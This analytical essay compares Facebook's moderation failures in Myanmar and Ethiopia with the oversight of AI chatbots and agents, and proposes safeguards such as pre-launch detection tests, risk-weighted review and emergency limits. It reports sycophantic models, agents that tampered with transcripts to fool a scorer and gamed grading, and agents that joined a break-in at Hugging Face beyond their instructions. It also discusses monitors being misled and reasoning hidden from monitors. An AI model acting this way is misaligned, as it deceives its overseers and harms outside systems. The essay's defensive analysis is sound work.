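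The general claim depends on three premises: the objective rewards harm, correction depends on local oversight, and companies distribute oversight more by cost and attention than by risk. Language models provide strong evidence for the first premise, mixed evidence for the second, and little evidence for the third.

Training on approval or test scores can reward flattery, lies and shortcuts, as the GPT-4o update, the simulations and Google's training run all show. But chatbot developers usually reward more than approval, and how much harm a proxy does depends on what else they reward. OpenAI combines user feedback with signals for accuracy and safety, and those signals had kept sycophancy down before April 2025.

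Fixing a language model depends less on local resources than fixing Facebook did. When OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o, it repaired the model for users in every language. Facebook could also change its ranking formula everywhere, but it had to build classifiers language by language. The best chatbots also refuse harmful requests almost as reliably in some low-resource languages as in widely spoken ones. But noticing a fault still takes local knowledge. In the therapy simulation, a developer could have withdrawn the model in a day, but only after looking at how it treated the susceptible 2% of users.

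Facebook's internal documents gave working hours, budgets and tiers of countries, but there is no comparable public record of how AI companies divide their monitoring among products, languages and internal uses. OpenAI says that the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, and that personal advice had not been a primary focus even though many people were using ChatGPT for it. This shows that OpenAI was slow to attend to a risk, but not that it neglected the risk to save money. The claim that AI companies share Facebook's priorities rests mostly on analogy.

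With both social media platforms and language models, reassuring averages can hide harm to some users. OpenAI wrote that its user trials lacked the right measures to show sycophancy in enough detail, and Williams and colleagues' models could harm every susceptible user while treating 98% of users well.

### What agents do that feeds don't

Unlike Facebook's ranking software, which had no representation of the people checking it, a capable agent may behave differently when it detects that someone is watching. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, tests whether models can work out facts about their own deployment and get around oversight, two abilities this behavior requires. It argues that a model that fails these tests very likely can't deceive its developers successfully, and applies that argument to the Gemini models of the time.

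OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed some of both abilities. At least 20% of those studied wrote about tampering with their transcripts, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people, and they usually discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. Dragan and Popa also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

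If agents learn to recognise monitoring, sampling becomes much less informative. Reviewers can use a clean random sample to estimate an upper limit on a feed's harm rate because the feed doesn't change when they look. If an agent misbehaves only when it finds no sign of a monitor, 3,000 clean tests give no upper limit on how often it misbehaves outside testing.

Human adversaries on Facebook hid from its moderators, as Myanmar's army did with its fake fan pages. But they had to work within Facebook's ranking system, which the company could change without their cooperation. A deceptive agent would be both the adversary hiding from oversight and the system that needs correcting.

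Agents can also do damage directly. A post on Facebook leads to violence only if people act on it, so the ranking's contribution is hard to measure. In the attack on Hugging Face, the logs record the agents breaking in, so the cause is easier to establish. But there is less time to intervene. Three weeks passed between the first post about Meareg Amare and his murder. At Hugging Face, one agent found a way to make the servers return data they shouldn't have early on 11 July, and hundreds of agents had joined the attack by that afternoon.

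The attack also didn't need a hostile user, since OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the intended method for each task. On a platform, propagandists look for places where they can get away with incitement. Without such a person directing it, an agent needs another reason to end up where oversight is weak. Many of the agents in July had a reason, because they had no legitimate way to complete their tasks.

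Chatbots fall between feeds and agents. If a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking medicine, the person still decides whether to stop, so it is difficult to establish what caused any harm, as it is with feeds.

Agents leave detailed records, which should make oversight easier. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, distinguishes between auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. OpenAI's logs were very useful for investigation. Within weeks, outsiders could reconstruct how the attack spread and read the agents' reasons for joining it, whereas nobody outside Facebook has obtained comparable records of how its ranking spread posts in Burmese. But the logs did not stop the attack, and a company can withhold them, as Facebook withheld its data.

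Future logs may also reveal less. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reported in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. One concern is reasoning that never appears as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

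### The objection that Facebook was only negligent

A sceptic could accept everything about Myanmar and Ethiopia and still deny that the cases have much to do with AI alignment. On this view, a company was careless, and the remedy is to make companies take more care.

Much of this is right. More reviewers would have removed many of the posts whatever the ranking formula, and the evidence for neglect is stronger than the evidence on how much the ranking contributed. The platform cases also can't show whether an AI model might come to resist correction, since Facebook's ranking software never resisted it.

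However, the objective, rather than neglect, explains why the feed rewarded angry reactions and why peace stickers in Myanmar reportedly made hateful posts more visible. An objective can be misaligned even if the software has no intentions.

Neglect is also part of the claim. Facebook would have done less harm with either good oversight in every language or a harmless objective. The same applies to a company that trains a chatbot on user approval and tests it only on typical users. The platform cases can't show that training produces harmful behaviour in language models. The GPT-4o update and Google's training run are better evidence of that because they involve language models themselves.

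### The objection that AI will make oversight cheap

A more optimistic objection is that the platforms failed because they lacked qualified reviewers, and that AI is ending this shortage. A language model can read Burmese at any hour, and a company can run as many copies as it can pay for. If every part of a deployment has a competent monitor, oversight won't be thin anywhere.

The Hugging Face investigation gives this view some support. The investigators wrote that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts. Routine monitoring should cost far less than reconstructing an entire incident. For the simpler task of finding explicit threats in a neglected language, cheap models will probably remove much of the shortage.

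But the same investigation shows how monitoring by AI can go wrong. The AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them, though they found no case where it had. Copies of one model may miss the same things, so adding more copies doesn't necessarily help.

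AISI treats its automated counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. To estimate how many it misses, the institute compared the monitor's results with examples that people had identified. This is feasible for cheating on a test, where someone can work out what happened, but much harder when a task takes an expert weeks to check, or when an answer concerns a rumour in a language that nobody at the company knows well enough to judge it.

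Better models also increase the amount of work to oversee. A company that can run a thousand monitors can also run a thousand more agents, which may attempt tasks that fewer people understand. Oversight improves only if the ability to check work grows faster than the amount of work that needs checking, and no one has a good measurement of this yet.

Making a problem easy to detect also doesn't give anyone the authority to act on it. Facebook's staff had already identified T. Raja Singh's posts as dangerous when the company's policy chief in India opposed punishing him. In April 2025, the measurements OpenAI could make easily favoured a launch, while a few people who had spent time talking to the model warned of a problem.

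## Monitoring agent deployments: practices and outside checks

Facebook often built its safeguards after a country was already in trouble, and OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update without a pre-launch test for sycophancy. Both companies could have tested beforehand whether anyone would notice the harm.

### Testing detection before release

Under this rule, a company doesn't launch a system in a language, or for a type of task, until its monitoring for that language or task has passed a test. Native speakers or specialists write roughly 200 harmful cases and 200 harmless ones. The company runs its monitors on these cases and launches only if the monitors catch, say, at least 80% of the harmful cases and flag no more than 10% of the harmless ones.

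Chatbots and agents complicate this, because a large language model can respond in many languages from launch, including ones the company hasn't announced. The company can still decide what an agent may do in each language. An agent might summarise documents in Tigrinya from launch, but need a person's approval to send a message or spend money until the monitor passes its tests in that language.

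No published study compares launches with and without such a rule, so the evidence for it is indirect. Companies' lists of supported languages are a poor substitute for a test. Qwen3Guard, for example, lists 119 languages, but its large version missed most hateful cases in Hindi written in Latin letters. A test of 200 cases would have revealed that before anyone relied on the model.

Writing and checking 400 test cases takes about 33 hours at five minutes each. Fixing a monitor that fails could take much longer, since Facebook typically needed a year to build a hate speech classifier and improve enforcement. Product teams will object to the delay. They could also point out that passing proves little if developers have trained the monitor on similar cases, which is a reason to keep the cases secret and replace them regularly. The company also has to repeat the test in every language after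 each update.

### Dividing 1,000 reviews

After an agent is launched, people still need to check some of its work. Suppose a company can review 1,000 of its agent's tasks a week. The agent handles customer service in English and Hindi, and mobile payments in Amharic. The company judges a harmful payment to be four times as bad as a harmful customer service answer, and sets the severity weight accordingly. All the numbers in this example are invented.

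| Slice | Tasks a week | Harmful tasks | Missed by software | Severity weight | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English service | 900,000 | 900 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Hindi service | 90,000 | 180 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Amharic payments | 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 4 | 320 |

The risk score is the number of harmful tasks the software misses, multiplied by the severity weight. The company gives each slice 100 reviews and divides the other 700 according to risk:

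**reviews = 100 + 700 × (slice's risk score ÷ total risk score)**

| Slice | Reviews split by traffic | Reviews split by risk |
|---|---|---|
| English service | 900 | 226 |
| Hindi service | 90 | 226 |
| Amharic payments | 10 | 548 |

If reviewers pick tasks at random from those the software didn't flag, they find about one harmful task a month under the traffic split. Under the risk split, they find between four and five a week, nearly all in Amharic.

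Using all 1,000 reviews on Amharic would find about eight harmful tasks a week, but nobody would notice if the English service got worse. The minimum of 100 also protects a slice whose risk score is too low, since the scores are only estimates. If the company knew of no harmful Amharic tasks because nobody had looked, the formula would give Amharic a score of zero and, without the minimum, no reviews. A more cautious company would calculate the scores from the highest harm rate consistent with its data. A new slice with 100 clean reviews could still have a harm rate of about 3%, so the company would keep reviewing it until it knew more.

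The main requirement is qualified people. At five minutes each, 548 Amharic reviews take about 46 hours, a little more than one person's full-time week. At half an hour each, which is more realistic for a long agent task, they take seven people a full week.

Managers of the English service could object that most of their customers' tasks now get less scrutiny. People can also disagree about severity, and Facebook defended its own uneven coverage as a ranking by severity. The company deploying the agents should therefore publish the weights and the resulting split, so that outsiders can tell whether the split follows risk.

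### Reporting channels with deadlines

Random checks will miss many things that local people notice. Meta tries to collect their warnings through its trusted partners, who have a separate channel for reporting dangerous posts. Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023) counted 465 partner organisations, all unpaid by Meta, representing 122 countries. Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media, is a partner itself. Some of Meta's rules, such as the one against false claims that could lead to imminent harm, depend on partners' judgement.

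Internews consulted 24 partners. Almost all of those it interviewed had waited more than a month for Meta to answer at least one report, and more than a third had waited several months. Meta took 232 days to answer one of Internews' own reports, about incitement against LGBT people. Some partners got faster answers by using WhatsApp or Signal to message Meta employees they knew, and two had stopped submitting reports.

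Ukrainian partners usually got a reply within 72 hours, but only after Russia's invasion in 2022. Ethiopian partners sent similar material through the same channel and regularly waited weeks or months. This suggests Meta could reply quickly when it made a country a priority.

At the time Meta refused to disclose its response times. Access Now (2023), a digital rights group, argued that counting partners was hardly sufficient if the programme didn't work, and asked the company to publish how long it took to reply. After a recommendation from the Oversight Board, it did. Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* gives these worldwide figures:

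| | April–June 2022 | April–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and accounts reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |

A median of one day and the partners' accounts can both be right. In 2022, 31% of cases took more than five days, and the median doesn't show how long those cases took. If Ukrainian partners sent many of the reports, the quick answers they received would also have lowered the median. Meta had declined to tell other partners about the review, so Internews could recruit only those it already knew, who may have been unusually dissatisfied.

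The number of reports also grew much faster than the share answered quickly. If the number of posts per case stayed the same, about two and a half times as many cases waited longer than five days in 2024 as in 2022. Meta breaks the figures down only by continent, so the average for Africa could hide long delays in Ethiopia.

A better channel would have a deadline for each level of danger, such as two hours for a threat against a named person. It would also have a rule for when Meta misses a deadline, such as automatically reducing the post's reach until someone looks at it. Facebook may have done the opposite in Myanmar in 2026, if Human Rights Myanmar is right that it automatically rejected reports when they reached a deadline. Each month, Meta would publish the share of deadlines it missed in each country.

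A partner could abuse automatic demotion to silence opponents. Limiting its use to vetted organisations and reversing mistakes quickly would reduce this risk. Partners also need pay and protection, because reporting a militia can be dangerous.

Removing a post late can be worse than leaving it up. In 2023, one of Meta's partners reported a video from Haiti that showed people trying to break into a police cell while someone called for a lynching. The video had been up for 11 days by then, and Meta took another eight days to remove it. The Oversight Board agreed that the video broke the rules on incitement but concluded that, after such a delay, Meta should have left it up as newsworthy.

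A company running AI agents needs to take calls from anyone whose computers the agents reach, including people who aren't its customers. Hugging Face wasn't using OpenAI's agents when they attacked it. The person who answers the calls needs the authority to shut the agents down.

### Emergency measures

Facebook staff called their emergency steps "break the glass" measures, after the sign on a fire alarm. These measures included limiting reshares, which staff had found effective in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and, around the 2020 US election, no longer recommending political groups.

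Some steps protected individuals instead of changing the ranking. Meta's *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (2021), published the month Meareg Amare was murdered, said the company had temporarily restricted who could see people's lists of friends and removed results from profile searches. Meta also let users hide their posts from non-friends. Restricting friend lists makes it harder to work out someone's ethnicity from their contacts, but these steps don't help if someone else posts that person's address.

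The second column lists similar steps an AI company could take. They are extrapolations from Facebook's measures, not a record of what any company has done.

| Facebook's measure | Possible equivalent for agents |
|---|---|
| Slow down fast-spreading reshares | Cap how many agents can run and how many actions each can take per hour |
| Stop recommending political groups | Stop agents from messaging one another |
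| Demote posts that may break the rules | Require a person's approval for risky actions |
| Hide lists of friends | Remove access to personal data |

None of these measures requires anyone to read what the agents write. They would also help when a monitor is unsure what is going on, provided something triggers them in time. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours, so a committee that meets weekly would be too slow to trigger them. A sudden rise in messages between supposedly isolated agents could trigger the limits automatically.

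Facebook withdrew most of its emergency measures within weeks or months, and Haugen and the company gave different reasons. Haugen told *60 Minutes* in 2021 that Facebook reversed them after the US election to prioritise growth over safety. Facebook said it had adjusted them in response to signals on the platform and information from law enforcement. It made some changes permanent, including the one to recommendations of political groups. Facebook's concern about MSI makes Haugen's explanation plausible. Gathimba adds that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing inciting posts because it wanted to protect MSI. If so, Facebook may have used even demotion to avoid removing posts.

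Staff time was another constraint. In an internal note that Platformer quotes, employees complained that they had recently had to "firefight" for an Indian election, clashes in Bangladesh and protests in Pakistan. The International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, says Meta assembled a quick-response team when a country crossed a risk threshold. Such a team could operate for up to a few months, the group says, but the war in Ethiopia lasted two years.

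A company can avoid some of this by deciding in advance what evidence would justify lifting a measure. For example, it could require four weeks in which people checking a random sample find harm below a set rate. A fall in the number of posts that software detects would not be enough.

The strongest objection to emergency measures is that they also slow useful information. In a region without reporters, a post reshared thousands of times may be the only warning that a militia is coming. Limits on agents would interrupt legitimate work, and a hospital that relied on an agent could suffer harm. Emergency limits should therefore have exceptions for such users, and the company has to work out those exceptions before an emergency.

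### Automated review of usage logs

Companies can also use AI to look for patterns across millions of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes an early system for this, built at Anthropic. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. The software then groups similar summaries, another model describes each group, and staff see the descriptions instead of the conversations. This lets them find problems they hadn't thought to look for. Clio revealed a network of accounts that were generating search-engine spam through conversations that looked harmless individually. It also showed that Anthropic's classifiers sometimes missed violations when users asked Claude to translate.

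Clio identified the correct topics 94% of the time in a test on made-up conversations whose topics the researchers knew. The test measured how well a model summarises ordinary subjects, not how often it detects harm. A system could correctly group Amharic conversations under "local politics" and still fail to flag that some of them are plans for an attack. A company can measure how often its system catches harm by planting harmful test conversations in each language and counting how many reach a human reviewer.

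Anthropic's *Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (2025) introduced a successor for agents, which summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. This shortens long records and can reveal harm that appears only across many interactions, such as a click farm, but each summary can leave out the one action that mattered.

Privacy advocates object that people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and legal troubles, and may not expect anyone to study the logs. Summarizing the conversations and removing names help protect privacy. Clio also discarded groups with too few users, since details about a small group could reveal who someone is.

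That protection can hide harm to people who use small languages. If the minimum is 500 users and an agent gives dangerous medical advice to 60 people who write in Tigrinya, staff would never see that group. *Urania* (2025), by Google researchers, adds random noise to the analysis to limit what anyone can learn about any one user. Unlike Clio, it guarantees this limit mathematically, but it can also miss small groups, because noise that barely affects a group of 100,000 can hide a group of 60. A company could send small groups to a few specially authorised reviewers instead of discarding them, though those users would then have less privacy than everyone else.

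Logs also aren't available for every deployment. Some business customers negotiate contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what others do with it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of these practices compulsory for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess the risks from their ranking and moderation every year, and again before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessments must account for regional and linguistic differences. Article 35 requires the platforms to reduce the risks they find.

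Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, what qualifications those people have and how accurate automated moderation is in each language. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request internal data through a national regulator. Facebook's critics in Myanmar had no such option. The act also requires platforms to prioritise reports from approved organisations called trusted flaggers, and Article 36 lets the European Commission require special measures in a crisis.

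Regulators have begun to enforce these rules. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

However, platforms only have to assess risks in the EU, and researchers who want data must study risks there too. A platform must count its moderators who work in Maltese, but not those who work in Burmese or Amharic, or even in Arabic or Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak. Researchers might be able to study Amharic posts that spread among Ethiopians in Germany, but they would have a harder time getting data on the same posts in Ethiopia.

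The simplest improvement would be for Meta to extend the table to every language in its menus, since it already has to produce the figures for 24 languages. Meta would need more native speakers to judge accuracy, but it could publish the number of moderators with almost no extra work.

The EU's AI Act imposes similar duties on providers of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as tools for screening job applicants. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The provider usually has up to 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

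These duties were due to start in August 2026. In July, amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they will probably be delayed too.

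Even then, many agents will fall outside these articles, because ordinary coding and office assistants aren't usually high-risk. Article 73 also wouldn't require a provider to report an incident in Addis Ababa to a European authority. Separate rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but it is less clear how those rules apply to a model the developer uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model.

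### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. OpenAI followed a month later with four organisations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

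The terms differ a good deal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes those for METR at Anthropic. The sources for OpenAI's terms are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

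| Evaluator | Access | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Risks from Anthropic's AI systems | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether monitoring would reveal it | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
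| METR, at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by reward, including failures its monitors missed | OpenAI's general terms, which include a period for disclosing problems before publication |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | OpenAI can ask for redactions; nothing about models it uses only internally |
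| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. To its credit, Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests the company refused.

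Even when an outside evaluator has broad access, the public may not learn much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this protected information that could help other developers. METR described the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

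In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR hasn't earned that trust because it has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR acknowledges the ties. Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement is the hardest objection to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. That could help, but Anthropic will be helping to design its own supervision.

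Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a safeguard missing in Swahili, which the company might fix mainly because of publicity.

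### Who looks at the least-watched deployments

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that many risks depend on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover all deployments. Facebook's critics should have been able to ask a similar question in 2017. Nobody in the table is responsible for answering that question for the whole company.

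The evaluators cover some areas that get little oversight. Apollo will check whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use, where no outside users can complain. METR will search one of OpenAI's training runs for failures that existing monitors missed, which will also help measure the detection rate. These are reasonable priorities after the Hugging Face attack.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only the largest training run, and a smaller run could easily have weaker monitoring. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. The OpenAI board committee responsible for safety will get the full report, so the findings could still lead to changes. The public won't know whether they do.

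None of the scopes described above includes how agents treat people who write in poorly served languages. The evaluators mostly specialize in deception and loss of control, so they have little reason to hire speakers of languages such as Amharic. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also warned at a conference that testing a model alone can miss the effects of the software around it. For instance, a company might connect a well-tested model to an untested payment system.

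One inexpensive fix would be for the company to give evaluators a list of every language, product and internal use, with the traffic, number of reviews and measured detection rate for each. The evaluators would then choose a few of the worst-covered entries to examine themselves. If the company couldn't produce the list, they would report that as a finding.

### Surveillance, censorship and withdrawal

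Better coverage means someone reads more of what people write. This is a modest intrusion for public posts, but an agent's records can include private emails, bank details and medical documents. A government fighting a civil war might demand those records.

The problem is worse in small languages. If a company has only five reviewers for a language, one of them may know the person whose messages they are reading, or belong to the other side of a conflict. Removing names before review, deleting logs quickly and hiring reviewers from more than one community would reduce the danger but not remove it. So there is a good case for starting with measures that don't require reading private messages, such as limits on what agents can do.

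The error rates of current tools justify the fear of censorship. A platform that deleted everything PolyGuard flagged would probably remove many posts that condemn hatred. But monitoring doesn't have to lead to removal. A flag can send a post to a human reviewer, and platforms can slow all reshares, which affects every side of an argument. Companies should also report wrongful removals alongside the harm they miss.

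Companies might also respond to stricter duties by withdrawing services. In October 2025, Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU, a rich market, rather than comply with a new law on the transparency of such ads. A company would have less reason to stay in a poor market. For people who rely on Facebook for news about a war, or on an agent for medical information, losing the service could be worse than having it badly monitored.

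How serious this is depends on the number of users. If testing and monitoring a language properly cost $500,000 a year, that would be about seven cents for each of Ethiopia's seven million Facebook users, which is not a convincing reason to leave. For a language with 50,000 users, it would be $10 each, and many companies would probably drop the language. Companies could share test cases and the cost of hiring native speakers for such languages, much as AfriHate covers fifteen languages in one dataset. They could also keep offering their agents with fewer permissions, so that someone writing in a small language could still ask an agent a question but not let it move money unsupervised.
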